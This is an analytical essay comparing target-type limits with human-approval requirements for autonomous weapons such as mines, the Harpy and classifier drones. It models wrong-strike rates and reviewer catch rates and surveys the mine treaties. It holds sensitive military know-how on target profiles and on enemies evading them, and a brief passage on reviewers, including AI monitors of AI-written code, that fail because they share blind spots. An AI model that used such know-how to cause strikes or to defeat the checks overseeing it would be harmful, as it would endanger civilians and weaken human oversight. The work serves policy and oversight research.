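# Limiting what a weapon may attack versus keeping a human in the loop: the evidence on control

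## The two kinds of limit and the weapons they apply to

An autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Such weapons existed before the term did, and they include land mines, some guns that defend ships against missiles, some torpedoes, and some drones that circle over an area until their sensors detect a target. States have discussed rules for these weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Two proposals recur in these discussions. A target-class limit restricts the kinds of target an autonomous weapon may strike, for example by allowing strikes on radars and incoming missiles but not on people. An autonomy limit requires a person to approve strikes, or at least to supervise them.

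### What sets the weapon off

After a soldier buries a mine and leaves, it explodes when enough weight compresses a spring inside it, whether that weight comes from an enemy soldier, a farmer or a large dog. *Target profiles* (2019), written by Richard Moyes for Article 36, a British non-profit that works on weapons policy, uses 10 kg as an indicative threshold for a mine against people and 150 kg for a mine against vehicles. The fuse's designer sets the threshold, possibly decades before anyone steps on the mine, and the soldier who lays it chooses only the location.

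The Harpy is a loitering munition, a cross between a drone and a missile, that homes on radar signals. *HARPY* (2025), a product brochure from its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), describes it as a "fully autonomous" weapon that finds and destroys enemy radars. According to IAI, crews can launch it without knowing where the radar is. People decide before launch which signals count as a target, and nobody has to approve the attack.

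A drone flies along a road with a camera and a learned classifier, which is software that sorts sensor data into classes using patterns learned from labelled examples. Engineers trained it on images with labels such as "tank" and "truck". They shaped what the software accepts by choosing the images, not by writing down a threshold, and they may not be able to state the result exactly. Weapons of roughly this sort were already being developed some years ago. *Slippery Slope* (2019), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes how the Turkish state-owned company STM was adding AI, including facial recognition, to its Kargu loitering munition. Moyes (2019), in *An outline for regulation and national-level questions for analysing policy orientations*, proposed a ban on weapons whose machine-learned conditions for striking are not known to commanders. Software that keeps learning after launch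 is a harder case, because nobody has fixed those conditions even at activation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation at the origin of the Geneva Conventions, argues in its late 2025 position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that such a weapon would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and so unlawful.

The mine, the Harpy and the classifier drone share hardly any hardware, but each strikes when sensor readings match a target profile, the set of readings (weight, radar signal, heat, shape) that triggers a strike. Article 36 contrasts this with a rifle or an ordinary bomb, whose user picks a place and a time. The user of an autonomous weapon picks what to strike and leaves the exact place and time open, within some area and period. The profile is a stand-in for the thing the user wants to hit. A crude profile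 also matches things nobody meant to attack, while a very narrow one misses real targets whose readings are slightly off. A commander who wants to hit armoured vehicles with a weapon that responds to engine heat therefore has to know that a family car also fits the profile.

A weapon has a human in the loop if a person must approve each strike, and a human on the loop if the weapon acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A weapon with a human on the loop is autonomous under the definition above, but one that waits for approval is not, however much of the flying and searching its software does.

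### Three legal rules

Much of the argument for either limit rests on international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report of the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), summarises the most relevant rules. The rule of distinction allows forces to attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. It also outlaws attacks with a weapon that its user cannot direct at a specific military objective. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires the people who plan and carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that keep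 civilian harm low, and to cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful.

People must carry out these duties, and with autonomous weapons they must do so early, because the user does not know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. Boulanin and colleagues hold that the attack starts at activation, since from then on anything in the area that fits the profile is in danger. On another reading, it starts only when the weapon detects or selects a target. If Boulanin and colleagues are right, the user must judge in advance every strike that could follow. That is feasible for a gun that fires at incoming rockets for a few minutes over an empty perimeter, but much less so for a drone that spends hours over a town, where a house stops being a lawful target as soon as the enemy soldiers inside it leave.

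That example turns on a legal distinction within the class of military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if its destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. A tank, a warship or a military radar qualifies by nature because it is military in itself. Other objects qualify only through circumstance, and the ICRC's examples include a hill, a hotel that temporarily houses troops, and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. In case of doubt, the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions presumes that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is civilian. A sensor can detect the shape of a truck but not that an army is using it, and the same truck may carry fleeing civilians a few hours later. A submarine's sonar signature is more stable evidence of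 military status. Even for objects that are military by nature, the evidence is incomplete because the strike must still offer an advantage in the circumstances of the moment, which is one reason lawyers argue over the category.

### Machines against machines

John S. Canning, a chief engineer at the US Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, stated an early, blunt version of the target-class limit in *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, a set of slides from about 2006. To avoid killing someone by accident, forces at the time kept an operator in the weapons-release loop, which "welded" one person to each armed unmanned system. Canning called this a "performance- and cost-killer" for large numbers of systems. He proposed letting machines target other machines and leaving the targeting of people to people. Armed robots would automatically identify and destroy the enemy's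 weapons. If forces needed to attack a person, an operator would take remote control. A "Dial-a-Level" setting would switch between the two modes.

In this version, the operator could be removed only if the weapon was limited to certain classes of target. Canning did not think that the law required this limit. The slides quote a US Air Force lawyer to the effect that attacking a gunman and attacking the gun are often legally the same, but Canning chose to rule out some lawful targets for autonomous systems. He also claimed precedents that attacked "either the bow, or the arrow, but not the archer", among them the Phalanx gun, which defends ships against missiles, and the CAPTOR sea mine, which released a torpedo at submarines and ignored surface ships.

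Canning accepted that attacks on machines could still kill people as a secondary consequence, such as the crew of a submarine. His proposal also covered weapons in the enemy's hands. The robot would first warn the enemy, or use non-lethal means, to get them to drop the weapon, and someone who kept hold of it could die. The proposal treats a rifle as a machine even while someone is carrying it, but any sensor that looks for rifles will also find the people carrying them. The ICRC's limits are stricter: it would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and allow the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature.

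### Meaningful human control

The best-known wording of the autonomy limit comes from Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), which challenged British policy. Ministers had promised that weapons would always remain under human control. But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had called it "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to one that fires based on its own sensor data, and had judged this lawful if the system could properly assess the legal principles. *Killer Robots* called for a treaty duty of "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, with at least three requirements: the operator must have adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the weapon's effects; a person must take a positive action to start the attack; and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

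Moyes (2016), in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, says that Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control". It spread quickly. At the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, in May 2014, Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported human control over individual attacks, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control*. But people soon began to leave out "over individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes the resulting confusion over whether people should control the weapon, its critical functions, or each attack. The Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* takes the strict view that people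 should control individual attacks and not just the overall operation.

Under the loosest of these readings, a mine is under human control because somebody chose to lay it. Article 36 notes in its paper that nobody envisages a fully autonomous weapon without a person who sets some parameters for its mission, and insists that setting parameters is not enough by itself.

### Four limits together

The ICRC does not choose between the two proposals. The ICRC's *Statement of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2021) to the Geneva talks asks states for two prohibitions, on autonomous weapons with effects that users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on those that target people. For all other autonomous weapons it asks for a combination of four kinds of limit:

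- on the type of target, for instance only objects that are military by nature (negotiators in Geneva have removed a target limit from their own draft);
- on the duration, geographical area and scale of use, including how many strikes one weapon can make;
- on the situations of use, for instance only where no civilians or civilian objects are present;
- on the human–machine relation, so that a person can supervise the weapon and intervene or switch it off in time.

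The ICRC says that armed forces already work roughly this way. They use most autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians, and an operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the main exception. The same paper warns of a drift towards more kinds of target and more situations.

Boulanin and colleagues had sorted the measures differently a year before the statement, after a workshop in Stockholm in 2019. They distinguish controls on the weapon's parameters of use (target type, time, area, fail-safes), controls on the environment, and controls through human–machine interaction. Some experts at the workshop thought that better technology would eventually meet the legal difficulties and leave the user with less to do. Others thought that the law requires human judgement in each attack, however good the machine becomes. Both groups accepted all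 three types of control for practical purposes. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that limits on the weapon's parameters alone will rarely be enough, because most battlefields change too fast, and that people would need to supervise in all but "the most static and predictable" conditions. Their argument is legal and practical, and they did not measure how much a supervisor catches.

### Where the two limits meet

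Limiting a weapon to certain target types is a form of human control that people exercise before the weapon operates. The ICRC's *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016) separates three stages, in which people develop and program the weapon, people decide to activate it, and the weapon then operates. People choose target types in the first two stages, and they approve or supervise attacks in the third. The paper asks whether control in the first two stages can make up for little or none in the third, and most of the dispute between the two limits is about that question. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control*, likewise list as an open issue how far designers can program human control into the technology. American policy already gives the earlier choice some weight. Watts explains in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to the British Parliament, that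 the Pentagon's directive on autonomy has a separate "semi-autonomous" class, which includes homing munitions for use against target categories that people specified beforehand.

Article 36, which coined the slogan for the autonomy limit, later moved some way towards limiting targets. Its 2019 paper on target profiles proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and allowing others to operate within controlled times and places.

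Many fielded systems combine both kinds of limit. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) records a 2016 meeting at which a speaker described C-RAM, a gun system that defends bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. It fires only at incoming projectiles and only inside zones that its computer calculates from the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft. A commander switches it on, watches it and can switch it off. The speaker knew of no reports of collateral damage in eleven years. A participant doubted that a person could intervene at such speed, and was told that the system runs only for limited periods. The evidence doesn't show which limit was responsible for this record, but the reply suggests that human supervision was perhaps not the main one.

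IAI's loitering munitions show that the two limits can be applied separately. The Harpy attacks only radars and does so without an operator's approval. The Harop has a camera seeker and can attack tanks, command posts and supply depots, but IAI's *HAROP* (2025) describes an operator who stays in the loop and can abort the strike. This arrangement is common. Many loitering munitions reportedly need an operator's approval, which Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2021) links to the number of civilians and civilian objects on land. The smaller Mini Harpy combines both weapons' seekers. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises automatic search and engagement of targets "of all types", with a choice between a man in the loop and fully autonomous operation. In the autonomous mode, neither limit is built in.

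### The test

To compare the two limits, we have to look at how each performs when the other is weak or absent. The first question is which more reliably prevents wrong strikes, meaning strikes on a person or object that the user did not intend, or was not allowed, to attack. The target-class limit fails when the target profile accepts something outside the class, and the autonomy limit fails when the person approves a wrong strike or has no time to stop it.

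Both kinds of limit also have military drawbacks. Under the ICRC's version of the target-class limit, a commander could not use an autonomous weapon against an ammunition truck that the enemy borrowed from a civilian, even if the truck was a lawful target. An autonomy limit would allow the attack, but it ties up operators, needs a working link to the weapon, and takes time that a crew under rocket fire may not have.

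It also matters whether outsiders can check that an armed force keeps the limit. An inspector can test a mine's fuse by loading it with weights. The inspector can also test a classifier by running images through it, though no finite set of images will reveal its whole target profile. An approval requirement may be harder to check than either. When the manufacturer offers approval as an option, as with the Mini Harpy, an inspector who examined the drone would probably learn little about whether anyone approved its last strike.

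## A simple model of how each limit reduces wrong strikes

A wrong strike by an autonomous weapon has three ingredients. The weapon meets something that is not a lawful target, the sensor readings fit the target profile anyway, and nobody stops the attack. Multiplying the three gives the expected number:

> wrong strikes = non-targets met × false match rate × (1 − catch rate)

The false match rate is the share of non-targets that the profile wrongly accepts. The catch rate is the share of those wrong matches that a human reviewer stops, and it is zero if nobody reviews them. The number of non-targets met is itself a product:

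> non-targets met = encounter rate × area × duration

The encounter rate is the number of non-targets that the weapon meets per square kilometre per hour. Each kind of limit changes a different term in the model. A target-class limit lowers the false match rate, and human approval raises the catch rate. The ICRC's proposed limits on duration and area reduce the number of non-targets the weapon meets. Its proposal to keep weapons away from places with civilians also reduces that number, by lowering the encounter rate.

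Weapons engineers already use most of this formula. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, a paper from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, modelled munitions that search an area alone and attack whatever their software recognises as a target. He multiplied the density of confusable objects by the chance that the software accepts one to get the rate of false attacks per square kilometre, then multiplied that rate by the area to get the expected number of false attacks. His formula has no term for a human decision. He treated false attacks as independent random events, so the chance of having none is e raised to the power of minus the expected number. For example, if the expected number is one, the chance of none is 37%.

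Jacques studied military success rather than civilian protection, but his results show that commanders have their own reasons to want few false matches. A munition that destroys itself on the wrong object can't go on to attack its target. A single munition might search 50 square kilometres for one target, with an 80% chance of recognising it and an 80% chance of then destroying it. If it would make one false attack per 1,000 square kilometres, his equations put its chance of success at about 62%. That chance falls to 50% at one false attack per 100 square kilometres and to 13% at one per 10.

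### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. A weapon meets 1,000 objects, of which 10 are lawful targets and 990 are not. A broad profile, perhaps one that responds to any warm engine, accepts 5% of the non-targets and 9 of the 10 targets. A narrow profile, perhaps one that responds only to the heat pattern of a certain tank, accepts 0.1% of the non-targets and 4 of the 10 targets. For the moment, the reviewer approves every real target and every strike hits. (A gun can strike many times. For munitions that destroy themselves, the figures describe a group large enough to attack everything that matches.)

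| Profile | Catch rate | Wrong strikes | Lawful targets struck | Wrong strikes per lawful target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0 (no reviewer) | 49.5 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Broad | 0.5 | 24.75 | 9 | 2.75 |
| Broad | 0.9 | 4.95 | 9 | 0.55 |
| Narrow | 0 (no reviewer) | 0.99 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Narrow | 0.9 | 0.099 | 4 | 0.025 |

Lawful targets are so rare that 85% of the broad profile's 58.5 matches are wrong, even though it rejects 95% of non-targets. A reviewer who catches nine in ten of the wrong matches prevents about 45 wrong strikes. The same reviewer prevents fewer than one with the narrow profile. The proportional cut is tenfold in both cases, and with the narrow profile it lowers the chance of at least one wrong strike from 63% to 9%, which matters if a single one would be a disaster. But a force that is short of reviewers would do better to assign them to its broad profiles.

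### The break-even catch rate

How good must the reviewer be for the broad weapon with a human in the loop to match the narrow weapon with nobody watching? The two are equal when 0.05 × (1 − catch rate) = 0.001, so

> break-even catch rate = 1 − 0.001/0.05 = 0.98

The reviewer has to stop 49 of every 50 wrong matches to do as well as the narrow weapon does unsupervised. A reviewer who stops 45 of 50 leaves five times as many wrong strikes as the narrow weapon makes. If both weapons meet the same objects, the number of objects cancels out, so the result doesn't depend on the area or the duration. It depends only on how much lower the narrow profile's false match rate is. If that rate is a tenth of the broad profile's, the reviewer has to stop 90% of wrong matches, and if it is half, 50% is enough.

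This comparison is somewhat unfair to the broad weapon, which strikes more than twice as many lawful targets. Counting wrong strikes per lawful target struck lowers the break-even catch rate to 0.955, which is still demanding.

Sometimes a profile can't be usefully narrowed. Article 36 argues that sensors are unlikely to have a reliable marker for "combatant", because people move in and out of that status and civilians can look or behave like fighters. If so, a profile for enemy soldiers would accept civilians at nearly the same rate as a profile for people in general. The break-even catch rate would be close to zero, so almost any competent reviewer would prevent more wrong strikes than refining the profile would. A target-class limit can still prevent these strikes, but only by excluding people altogether.

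### What each limit costs

The narrow profile in the example misses six of the ten lawful targets. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable if a designer makes the same sensor and software stricter. For an experiment in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, simulated a classifier at two settings. The stricter setting flagged 87% of the things it was meant to find and 13% of the rest. The looser one flagged 99.6% of the things it was meant to find and 65% of the rest. The classifier could tell the two groups apart equally well at both settings, and only its threshold differed.

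Signal detection theory, which Douer and Meyer used, measures that ability by the detection sensitivity, the distance in standard deviations between the average readings of the two groups. Theirs was 2.3. On the same assumptions (bell-shaped readings with equal spread), the broad profile in the worked example has a sensitivity of about 2.9 and the narrow one about 2.8, so they could be the same weapon with two different threshold settings. The fiftyfold fall in the false match rate therefore needs no better technology, and the whole trade-off is more missed tanks.

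A target-class limit is more useful when the sensor can distinguish the class well from everything else. Article 36 gives the example of a system that recognises the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships, which few if any other objects would match. Boulanin and colleagues accept that a user activating a weapon may sometimes reasonably assume that everything that fits the target profile will be a military objective. They give naval vessels and incoming missiles as examples, on the condition that the nature of the target does not change while the weapon operates. A limit to "vehicles" would be much less useful, because that class includes lorries and ambulances.

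Sending more munitions with the narrow profile recovers only part of the loss. Jacques points out that whatever made the first munition miss a target, such as its angle of approach, will often make the second miss it too, so he recommends different flight paths.

Requiring approval also means missing some real targets, because the reviewer will reject some and others will leave while the reviewer decides. If the reviewer rejects one real target in ten, and a fifth of the rest have gone by the time approval arrives, the broad profile's nine lawful targets fall to about six and a half. That is still more than the narrow profile's four, which is the best military argument for the autonomy limit. But the broad profile requires about 58 decisions, compared with five for the narrow one. At a minute each, the 58 decisions would take about an hour, and the matches may all come in the same ten minutes.

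Jacques simulated a version of this trade-off in which the second opinion came from another munition. Two munitions searched for one target, and neither attacked unless both agreed. Each recognised a real target 80% of the time, so both recognised it only 64% of the time. When false attacks were common and warheads weak, the second check raised the chance of success from 14% to 38%. When false attacks were rare and warheads strong, the chance fell slightly, from 72% to 70%, because avoiding false attacks did not make up for the real targets missed. A person may be a better judge than a second munition, but requiring their agreement would still prevent some false attacks and miss some real targets.

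### When the rates change

The model so far uses fixed values for the false match rate and the catch rate. In the field, both depend on where the weapon is and what the enemy does, so values from engineering tests or experiments with operators may not hold in the next war.

Where a weapon searches affects how many non-targets it meets and how easily it mistakes them for targets. Jacques expects far more false attacks in a search for a command van around a highway intersection than in a search for a missile launcher in the desert. In his numerical example, a munition falsely attacks three types of non-target 5%, 10% and 20% of the time. If these types make up 60%, 10% and 30% of the objects in the area, the average false match rate is 10%. The same munition with the same software would have a rate of 20% in a place with only the most confusing type and 5% in a place with only the least confusing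 type.

The enemy can deliberately change these rates. If they learn which readings trigger a strike, they can alter their equipment so that it no longer matches, or make harmless objects match. They can also drive among civilian traffic, which raises the number of non-targets the weapon encounters without changing the profile. Many matches at once may also lower the catch rate, since the reviewer has less time for each.

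Even a weapon with a very good profile can become likely to make a wrong strike if it stays active long enough. Suppose a single-use weapon with the narrow profile, which has a false match rate of 0.1%, lies beside a path that ten non-targets pass every day. The chance of a wrong strike is about 7% in the first week and 97% over the first year, unless a real target sets the weapon off first. Nobody is likely to supervise it for a year, so the catch rate is probably zero for most of that time. Article 36 makes the general point that the gap between what the user intended and what the weapon does widens with time and with the number of things it encounters.

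Shorter use therefore reduces wrong strikes, but halving the duration also halves the number of lawful targets the weapon meets, so the ratio of wrong strikes to lawful ones does not change. To improve the ratio by choosing time and place, a commander has to find an area with few non-targets, such as open sea or the airspace over a base under rocket attack.

The formula also omits harm to people near a lawful target. If a family walks past a tank as the weapon attacks it, the model counts no wrong strike, because the profile correctly matched a tank. A target-class limit would protect the family only if it excluded tanks. A person watching a live picture might see the family and stop the attack, and the break-even calculation leaves out this benefit of the autonomy limit.

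### When the reviewer and the machine make the same mistakes

Multiplying by (1 − catch rate) is correct if the catch rate is for the wrong matches that the reviewer sees. A catch rate from a test on ordinary non-targets will usually be too high, because the profile has already filtered out the objects that look nothing like a target, which leaves the reviewer with the harder ones.

Jacques's three types of non-target show how large the effect can be. A munition falsely attacks 10% of them on average, but a second, identical munition accepts 14.5% of the objects the first falsely attacked, because those objects are disproportionately of the most confusing type. The catch rate is therefore 0.855 rather than 0.9, and wrong strikes are 45% higher than multiplying the two 10% rates would suggest. This happens even if the munitions do not communicate, as long as some objects are harder than others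 for both.

The problem also affects the best result in the table, the narrow profile with a reviewer. The few non-targets that pass a narrow profile probably look a lot like tanks, so a person who catches 90% of the broad profile's mistakes may catch far fewer of these. If the reviewer catches only half of them, the expected number of wrong strikes rises from 0.099 to about 0.5, which is still the lowest of any combination.

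A reviewer catches fewer wrong matches when they rely on the same sensor picture as the weapon. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a paper on AI systems that review code written by other AI systems, describes the extreme case: if two checkers have the same blind spots, their joint miss rate approaches that of either one alone. For a weapon, this would mean that the reviewer catches almost none of its wrong matches. An intermediate case is more plausible. Suppose the picture itself is misleading in a fifth of the broad profile's wrong matches, for example because a lorry under a tarpaulin looks like an armoured vehicle on the screen, and the reviewer catches 90% of the others. The overall catch rate is then 0.72, and the weapon makes about 14 wrong strikes instead of five. If the picture is misleading in more than one wrong match in fifty, no reviewer who relies on it can reach the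 break-even rate of 0.98.

A human reviewer can help mainly because people and classifiers often make different mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software built and tested by AI, cites evidence that small changes to an image that reliably fool learned classifiers affect people only under severe time pressure, and much less even then. It also warns that the independence of a particular person's errors from a particular machine's has to be measured, and that a badly organised review can easily destroy it. A weapon that gives its operator a few seconds and a picture already labelled "tank" might do that. The question is an old one in medicine, where Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2002), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied how to estimate the failure rate of a person who reads X-ray films for cancer with a computer's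 help. They based their approach on the correlation between human and machine failures.

Designers could also add a second automatic check, a profile of things the weapon must not strike. Article 36 discusses a weapon that holds fire if it detects an ambulance or a medical emblem. In the model, this check works like a reviewer with its own catch rate, though it probably shares the weapon's sensors. Article 36 also objects on legal grounds that such a list protects only what somebody thought to encode, whereas the law presumes that things in general are civilian.

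### How much the human adds

A reviewer can have independent information and still change few outcomes. To measure the reviewer's influence, Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a ratio:

> human responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome, strike or no strike, and Y is the machine's classification. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero for a certain outcome and one bit for a fair coin toss. The numerator is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains after learning the machine's classification. If the operator approves everything the machine proposes, no uncertainty remains and the ratio is 0. If the classification gives no clue to the outcome, the ratio is 1.

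With the broad profile from the worked example, a reviewer who approves all real targets and catches 90% of wrong matches scores 44%, and one who catches half of them scores 27%. A reviewer who ignores the screen and approves strikes by tossing a coin scores 31%, more than the one who catches half, while rejecting half of the real targets. The ratio measures how much influence the reviewer has, including harmful influence.

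Douer and Meyer applied it to an imaginary weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with an operator who makes the final decision. The operator and the machine observe different, uncorrelated properties of the object, such as its appearance and its electromagnetic signature. The operator also knows exactly how accurate the machine is and weighs its classification rationally. Under these assumptions, the operator's share falls below 20% once the machine's detection sensitivity is more than twice the human's, and it is close to zero beyond three times. If the human's sensitivity is more than three times the machine's, the operator's share is close to 100%. Whether the human is in the loop or on the loop makes no difference, because the operator has the same information in both cases, although this ignores the time a decision takes. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding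 a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

That conclusion depends on the machine being a much better judge than the operator and on their thresholds being similar. When the thresholds differ by more than a factor of ten, a rational operator follows the machine less, and the share rises to 40–50% even with a machine three times as sensitive. A weapon that flags objects very readily therefore leaves its operator more to decide.

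Their 2019 experiment tested the prediction on 60 students, who played factory inspectors and judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green light showed a classifier's classification of each item. The experimenters fixed each student's sensitivity by controlling how hard the rectangles were to tell apart. When the students had a sensitivity of 1 and the classifier 2.3, the predicted human share was 12%, but the measured share was 46%. These students overrated their own judgement and overruled the light too often. Their combined sensitivity with the classifier was 2.0, so they would have done better if they had always followed the light. When the sensitivities were reversed, the predicted share was 87% and the measured share was 85%. The students had up to 30 seconds for each rectangle and no lives were at stake, so the figures are a poor guide to how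 a crew would act under fire, but they show that a person can contribute a great deal to a decision and make it worse.

Calculating the ratio requires many repeated decisions by an operator and a machine that both stay much the same. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, accept that learning or fatigue breaks this condition, and advise limiting the calculation to stable periods. Because a single strike gives no distribution from which to calculate entropy, they propose two other measures for an inquiry into one event: how far the operator's own information shaped the final estimate, and how reasonable the chosen action was given everything the operator knew at the time.

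## What the mine and cluster munition treaties limited, and whether states complied

States have negotiated limits on mines, the oldest autonomous weapons, for more than a century. The treaties are evidence of which limits governments will accept, whether governments keep to them when war seems near, and how far outsiders can check. The treaties limit different terms of the model. The 1907 rules for sea mines mostly restricted duration. The 1996 rules for land mines added fences, which reduce the number of civilians who come across a mine. The 1997 ban excluded people as targets, unless a soldier sets off the device.

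### Sea mines in 1907

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 restricts "automatic contact mines", which explode when a ship touches them. In the text published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, Article 1 forbids navies to lay an unanchored mine unless it becomes harmless within an hour of leaving the control of the person who laid it. An anchored mine may stay dangerous while it is moored but must become harmless if it breaks loose. Article 2 forbids laying contact mines off an enemy's coasts and ports solely to stop merchant ships.

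None of these rules limits what a mine may strike. A contact mine cannot distinguish a battleship from a liner. The one-hour limit reduces the time in which a drifting mine can hit the wrong ship. The hour begins when human control ends, so the negotiators were already tying how long a mine could stay armed to the absence of a person. Article 2 is the weakest of the rules because it depends on the navy's purpose, and a navy can nearly always claim another.

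There is almost no record of compliance with the 1907 convention on submarine mines. The article *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, which reviews state practice since then, concludes that the convention has never strictly applied in any war, because a clause made it binding only if every country in the war had joined. Bulgaria, for example, fought in the First World War and signed the convention but never ratified it, according to Verdragenbank's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*, a Dutch government list of the parties.

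The convention also leaves out influence mines, which react to a passing ship without touching it. Its negotiators defined the weapon by its trigger, and navies later adopted other triggers. The same could happen to a rule on autonomous weapons that names a particular technology. Despite this gap, the article finds that the convention influenced customary law on sea mines, the rules that bind states through their general practice, whether or not they have signed a treaty.

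### Fences and timers on land

The CCW opened in 1980 with a Protocol II on mines and booby-traps, which states tightened in 1996. *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes rules that restrict mines without banning them. Armies may not use anti-personnel mines that detectors can't find. They must keep long-lived anti-personnel mines inside fenced, marked and monitored areas. Anti-personnel mines used outside such areas must destroy themselves, and a backup mechanism must deactivate any that don't. The technical annex to *Amended Protocol II*, the full text published by the UN Mine Action Service (UNMAS), allows no more than one mine in ten to fail to destroy itself within 30 days and no more than one in a thousand to still work after 120 days.

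Timers cut the duration in the model. If the weapon beside the path in the earlier example destroyed itself after 30 days, its chance of a wrong strike would be about 26%, instead of 97% over a year. Fences cut the encounter rate instead, but only while they stand and somebody watches them. The people who monitor such a minefield keep civilians out but don't approve explosions, so they supervise the place rather than each strike. Timers are also easier for outsiders to check, because engineers can test a sample before anyone lays the mines, whereas an inspector has to visit the minefield to judge a fence, possibly during a war.

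These milder rules attracted states that refuse a ban. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the yearly survey by the international campaign against landmines and cluster munitions, lists India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea and the United States among the states bound by the amended protocol. Cuba and Uzbekistan are still bound by the 1980 version. But the same survey reports that Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022, causing hundreds of casualties and contaminating vast areas of land. That is hard to reconcile with a duty to fence mines or make them short-lived, but proving a breach would require knowing which mines Russian forces laid, where, and with what markings.

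### The ban of 1997

The states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, and in the 1990s they could not agree on a total ban on anti-personnel mines. A group of governments led by Canada negotiated one separately, the Mine Ban Treaty. In December 1997, 122 countries signed it in Ottawa, and it entered into force in March 1999. Members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. The treaty text published by UNMAS defines such a mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and able to injure or kill.

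Under that definition, a device is banned only if its target is a person and that person's own presence causes the explosion. An ICRC guide to the treaty describes anti-personnel mines as "victim" actuated. If a soldier watches a path and presses a switch when an enemy patrol arrives, the ban does not apply, because the soldier sets off the charge. If the soldier replaces the switch with a tripwire and walks away, the same charge becomes a banned mine.

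| | Target sets it off | Soldier sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| People | Banned | Outside the ban |
| Vehicles | Outside the ban | Outside the ban |

The treaty therefore combines a target-class limit with an autonomy limit, and it bans only mines that target people and are set off by their victims. An army can comply by using unsupervised anti-vehicle mines, or by having a soldier detonate charges against people. The treaty does not address anti-vehicle mines that blow up a bus. It also sets no standard for the judgement of the soldier, who may be tired or see only a shape in the dark. In the model's terms, it guarantees a reviewer for weapons used against people but does not set a minimum catch rate.

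Its negotiators accepted that narrow scope in exchange for an absolute rule inside it. The treaty allows no reservations, and the prohibition holds in war as well as in peace. An army can't argue that its mines have timers, or that it fenced them well. This makes checking much easier, because a banned mine is banned wherever an inspector finds it, in a depot or in a field. (Members may keep some for training. ICBL-CMC counted 62 that do, with Bangladesh and Finland each holding more than 12,000.)

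### Where the class of mines against people ends

Enemy engineers often clear anti-vehicle mines by hand, so some armies fit anti-handling devices, which set off the mine when someone tries to lift it. Because a person triggers that explosion, many anti-vehicle mines would have counted as anti-personnel mines under the mine treaty's definition without an exception. The negotiators therefore specified that a mine meant for vehicles "as opposed to a person" does not count as an anti-personnel mine just because it has an anti-handling device.

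The Mine Ban Treaty also defines an anti-handling device. *Antivehicle Mines with Antihandling Devices*, a Landmine Monitor fact sheet from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, quotes the definition, which says the device activates when somebody tries to "tamper with or otherwise intentionally disturb the mine". A farmer who accidentally hits the mine with a hoe has not tried to disturb it. Read literally, the treaty therefore does not count a device that such an accident can set off as an anti-handling device, and the mine loses its exemption from the ban. The campaign has pressed its reading of the treaty's definitions since the negotiations ended in 1997.

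The wording depends on a person's intent, which no fuse can detect. A fuse responds to tilt, pressure or movement, and a sapper's hand and a farmer's hoe can produce the same movement. Engineers can make the device less sensitive, so that only a firm pull sets it off, but a curious child can pull firmly. The same problem will arise with any sensor when the definition of a target class depends on what a person intends. It would affect a rule that let autonomous weapons attack "attackers" much more than one that let them attack radars.

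Some anti-vehicle mines raise a second problem, because a person can set off their main fuses. For example, a fuse that triggers at 60 kg falls between Article 36's indicative thresholds for the two kinds of mine. If "designed" refers to how the mine functions, a mine that explodes under a walking adult is an anti-personnel mine, even if its maker labels it otherwise. If it refers to the maker's purpose, a mine intended for vehicles is an anti-vehicle mine, even though a person can set it off.

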